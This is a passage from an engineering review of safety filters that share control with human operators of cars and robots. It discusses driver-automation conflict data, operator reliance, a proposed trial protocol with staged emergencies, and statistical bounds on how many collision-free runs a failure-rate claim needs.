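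Zhao and colleagues come closest with a measure of conflict, the average difference between the steering angles that the driver and the automation ask for. They compared their controller with two others using a modelled driver:

| Modelled driver's response to the obstacle | Controller | Collisions avoided | Steering difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The two comparison controllers | 83.7% and 89.2% | 71.8% and 74.9% |
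| Weak | Their own | 93.4% | 74.6% |
| Strong | The two comparison controllers | 100% and 100% | 24.1% and 26.3% |
| Strong | Their own | 100% | 17.9% |

The new controller reduced conflict between the driver and the automation only when the driver was already steering well. When the driver barely reacted, there was as much conflict as with the other controllers, and this is when a driver is most likely to resist a sudden correction. The driver model includes a reaction delay and a muscle response but no startle, so it cannot show what a distracted person does when the car suddenly swerves. Zhao and colleagues also tested the system on a full-size electric car at an initial speed of 45 km/h. They report that it prevented collisions and intervened close to the point where a collision would have become unavoidable. This supports the timing of the intervention on real hardware but does not replace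 a trial in which many drivers meet an unexpected obstacle.

### Reliance and the operator's own ability to stop

In the racing trial, drivers who had used either filter became slower when they drove without it in the last session, while the group that never had a filter kept improving, but the difference was not significant. In the maze, people who used the filter first took longer in their later unassisted run, which Chaubey and colleagues see as a possible sign of reliance.

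Slower driving may mean that people learned less while the filter was helping them, or that they sensibly took more care once they lost its protection, since it would be dangerous to keep driving as they had with the filter. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare unassisted collisions between people who had the filter first and people who did not. The maze study does not report this comparison.

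People took more risks with the filter on. One participant in the maze trial described choosing a "more aggressive (and shorter) route" with assistance and a slower one without it, always ready to stop. This is a benefit as long as every assumption in the proof holds, because the filter lets people use space they would otherwise avoid, but the same habit becomes dangerous if an assumption fails. In the earlier example of worn brakes, the run-time monitor detected the fault in time only if the operator had already braked gently, so an operator who leaves all the braking to the filter loses the monitor's early warning.

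None of the studies measured how well operators could stop the machine by themselves. The racing trial reports the last session mainly as lap times, which depend on steering and acceleration as well as braking. In the maze, people had to slow down because a goal counted only if the robot entered it slowly enough, but nobody measured how much room they needed. Zhao and colleagues leave braking to the driver and calculate what they call the driver's collision avoidance ability, but this depends only on the state of the car, so it is the same for an alert driver and a sleeping one. Their other measure compares the driver's current command with the best available one, which describes the driver but not how quickly the driver could stop.

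The operator's ability to stop the robot matters when the filter is off or has failed, or when the designer relies on the operator to help, and it is easy to measure. If months of using a filter slow an operator's reaction from 1 to 1.5 seconds, the delivery robot needs 4 m to stop instead of 3 m, and a warning distance based on the earlier reaction time is too short.

### A trial protocol

The following protocol is for the delivery robot at its usual speed of 2 m/s, but researchers can adapt it to other machines. Participants should be people who will operate the robot, or people with similar training and abilities.

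Three groups of 30 people drive the robot in the main session, one with a last-resort filter, one with a filter that corrects early, and one with no filter. Both filters use the same safe set, as in the racing trial, so they differ only in how they correct. Each group drives in only one condition because the maze trial found that the order of conditions can affect the results. All participants are told that a filter may be active. Before and after the main session, they all drive without a filter and stop the robot on a signal in an empty area to measure their reaction time and stopping distance. Ten minutes with a filter is too short for habits to form, so some participants should return after several weeks of regular use.

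During the main session, the researchers provoke emergencies at unpredictable times:

| Emergency | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A foam barrier drops 2 m ahead, where the automation can stop but a person usually cannot | Whether the operator accepts the stop or pushes against it |
| A barrier is visible from 8 m away | Whether the operator still brakes before the filter has to |
| The screen prompts the operator to drive forward just as a barrier appears | What happens when the operator strongly opposes the correction |
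| The filter brakes although nothing is there | Whether the operator understands the error, overrides it or switches the filter off |
| The filter is silently off and a barrier appears 5 m ahead | Whether the operator has come to rely on the filter |

For safety, the last test should be run in a simulator or in front of a soft barrier, with a researcher holding a separate emergency stop. Participants must agree beforehand to tests in which protection may be missing. The group without a filter skips the false braking, and its results in the other emergencies show how often people fail without help.

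The most important objective measure is whether the robot leaves its safe set. This will happen more often than a collision, so the same number of runs provides more information, and even one case contradicts the guarantee. The software should also record collisions, the operator's reaction time, every use of an override and the time needed for the task. To detect opposing inputs, it should compare the operator's command just before a correction with the commands over the next second. If the commands move away from the correction, the operator is resisting it. If they do not change, the operator may not have noticed it. Where the operator's force adds to the robot's, the operator's peak force against the correction shows whether the force limit assumed in the proof is realistic.

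After each session, participants rate their sense of control, trust and workload by responding to several statements about each, which the researchers have already tested for consistency. Participants should also explain in their own words why the robot braked at two or three recorded moments. The researchers can then compare these explanations with the log to check whether participants understood the corrections, since a rating of "made sense to me" doesn't show this.

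#### How many runs are enough

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with such a result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good from a few dozen runs upwards.

| Runs without a collision | 3/n | Exact bound |
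|---|---|---|
| 5 (peg on the robot arm) | 60% | 45% |
| 20 (shared runs on the legged robot, without ropes) | 15% | 14% |
| 66 (assisted maze runs) | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The 20 manual runs on the legged robot also ended without a collision, so they have the same bound as the shared runs. For the bound to apply to emergencies, only runs that contain one should count towards n.

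In the protocol, 30 people with ten emergencies each give 300 runs per group. But runs by the same person tend to be similar, because a careful operator is usually careful every time. If the correlation between one person's runs is 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to only about 158 independent ones (300 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.1), and the bound rises from 1 to 1.9 per cent. More people with fewer runs each would be better, especially since operators are more surprised by the first barrier than by the tenth. The 30 first encounters in each group therefore need a separate analysis, and even if all of them go well, the bound is about 10 per cent.

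If one run fails, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so a team that wants to claim a failure rate below 1 per cent needs 474 runs instead of 300. It must not discard the failure as a fluke and start again. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a filter that fails in 5 per cent of runs from one that fails in 1 per cent, researchers need about 280 independent runs with each filter.

Even a bound of 1 per cent is not very reassuring in daily use. A robot that meets one such emergency a week could still collide about once every two years, and a hospital with 50 robots could have a collision every two weeks. A bound of 0.01 per cent would require 30,000 emergencies, far more than a team can stage with people. A simulator can run that many with generated commands, but only for the kinds of behaviour its programmers thought of. Researchers can make these runs more realistic by replaying commands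 recorded in the trial, especially those from operators who were startled or pushed back, and varying their timing and strength. Recorded commands stay the same even when the simulated robot moves differently, so a smaller group of people should repeat the emergencies whenever the filter changes.
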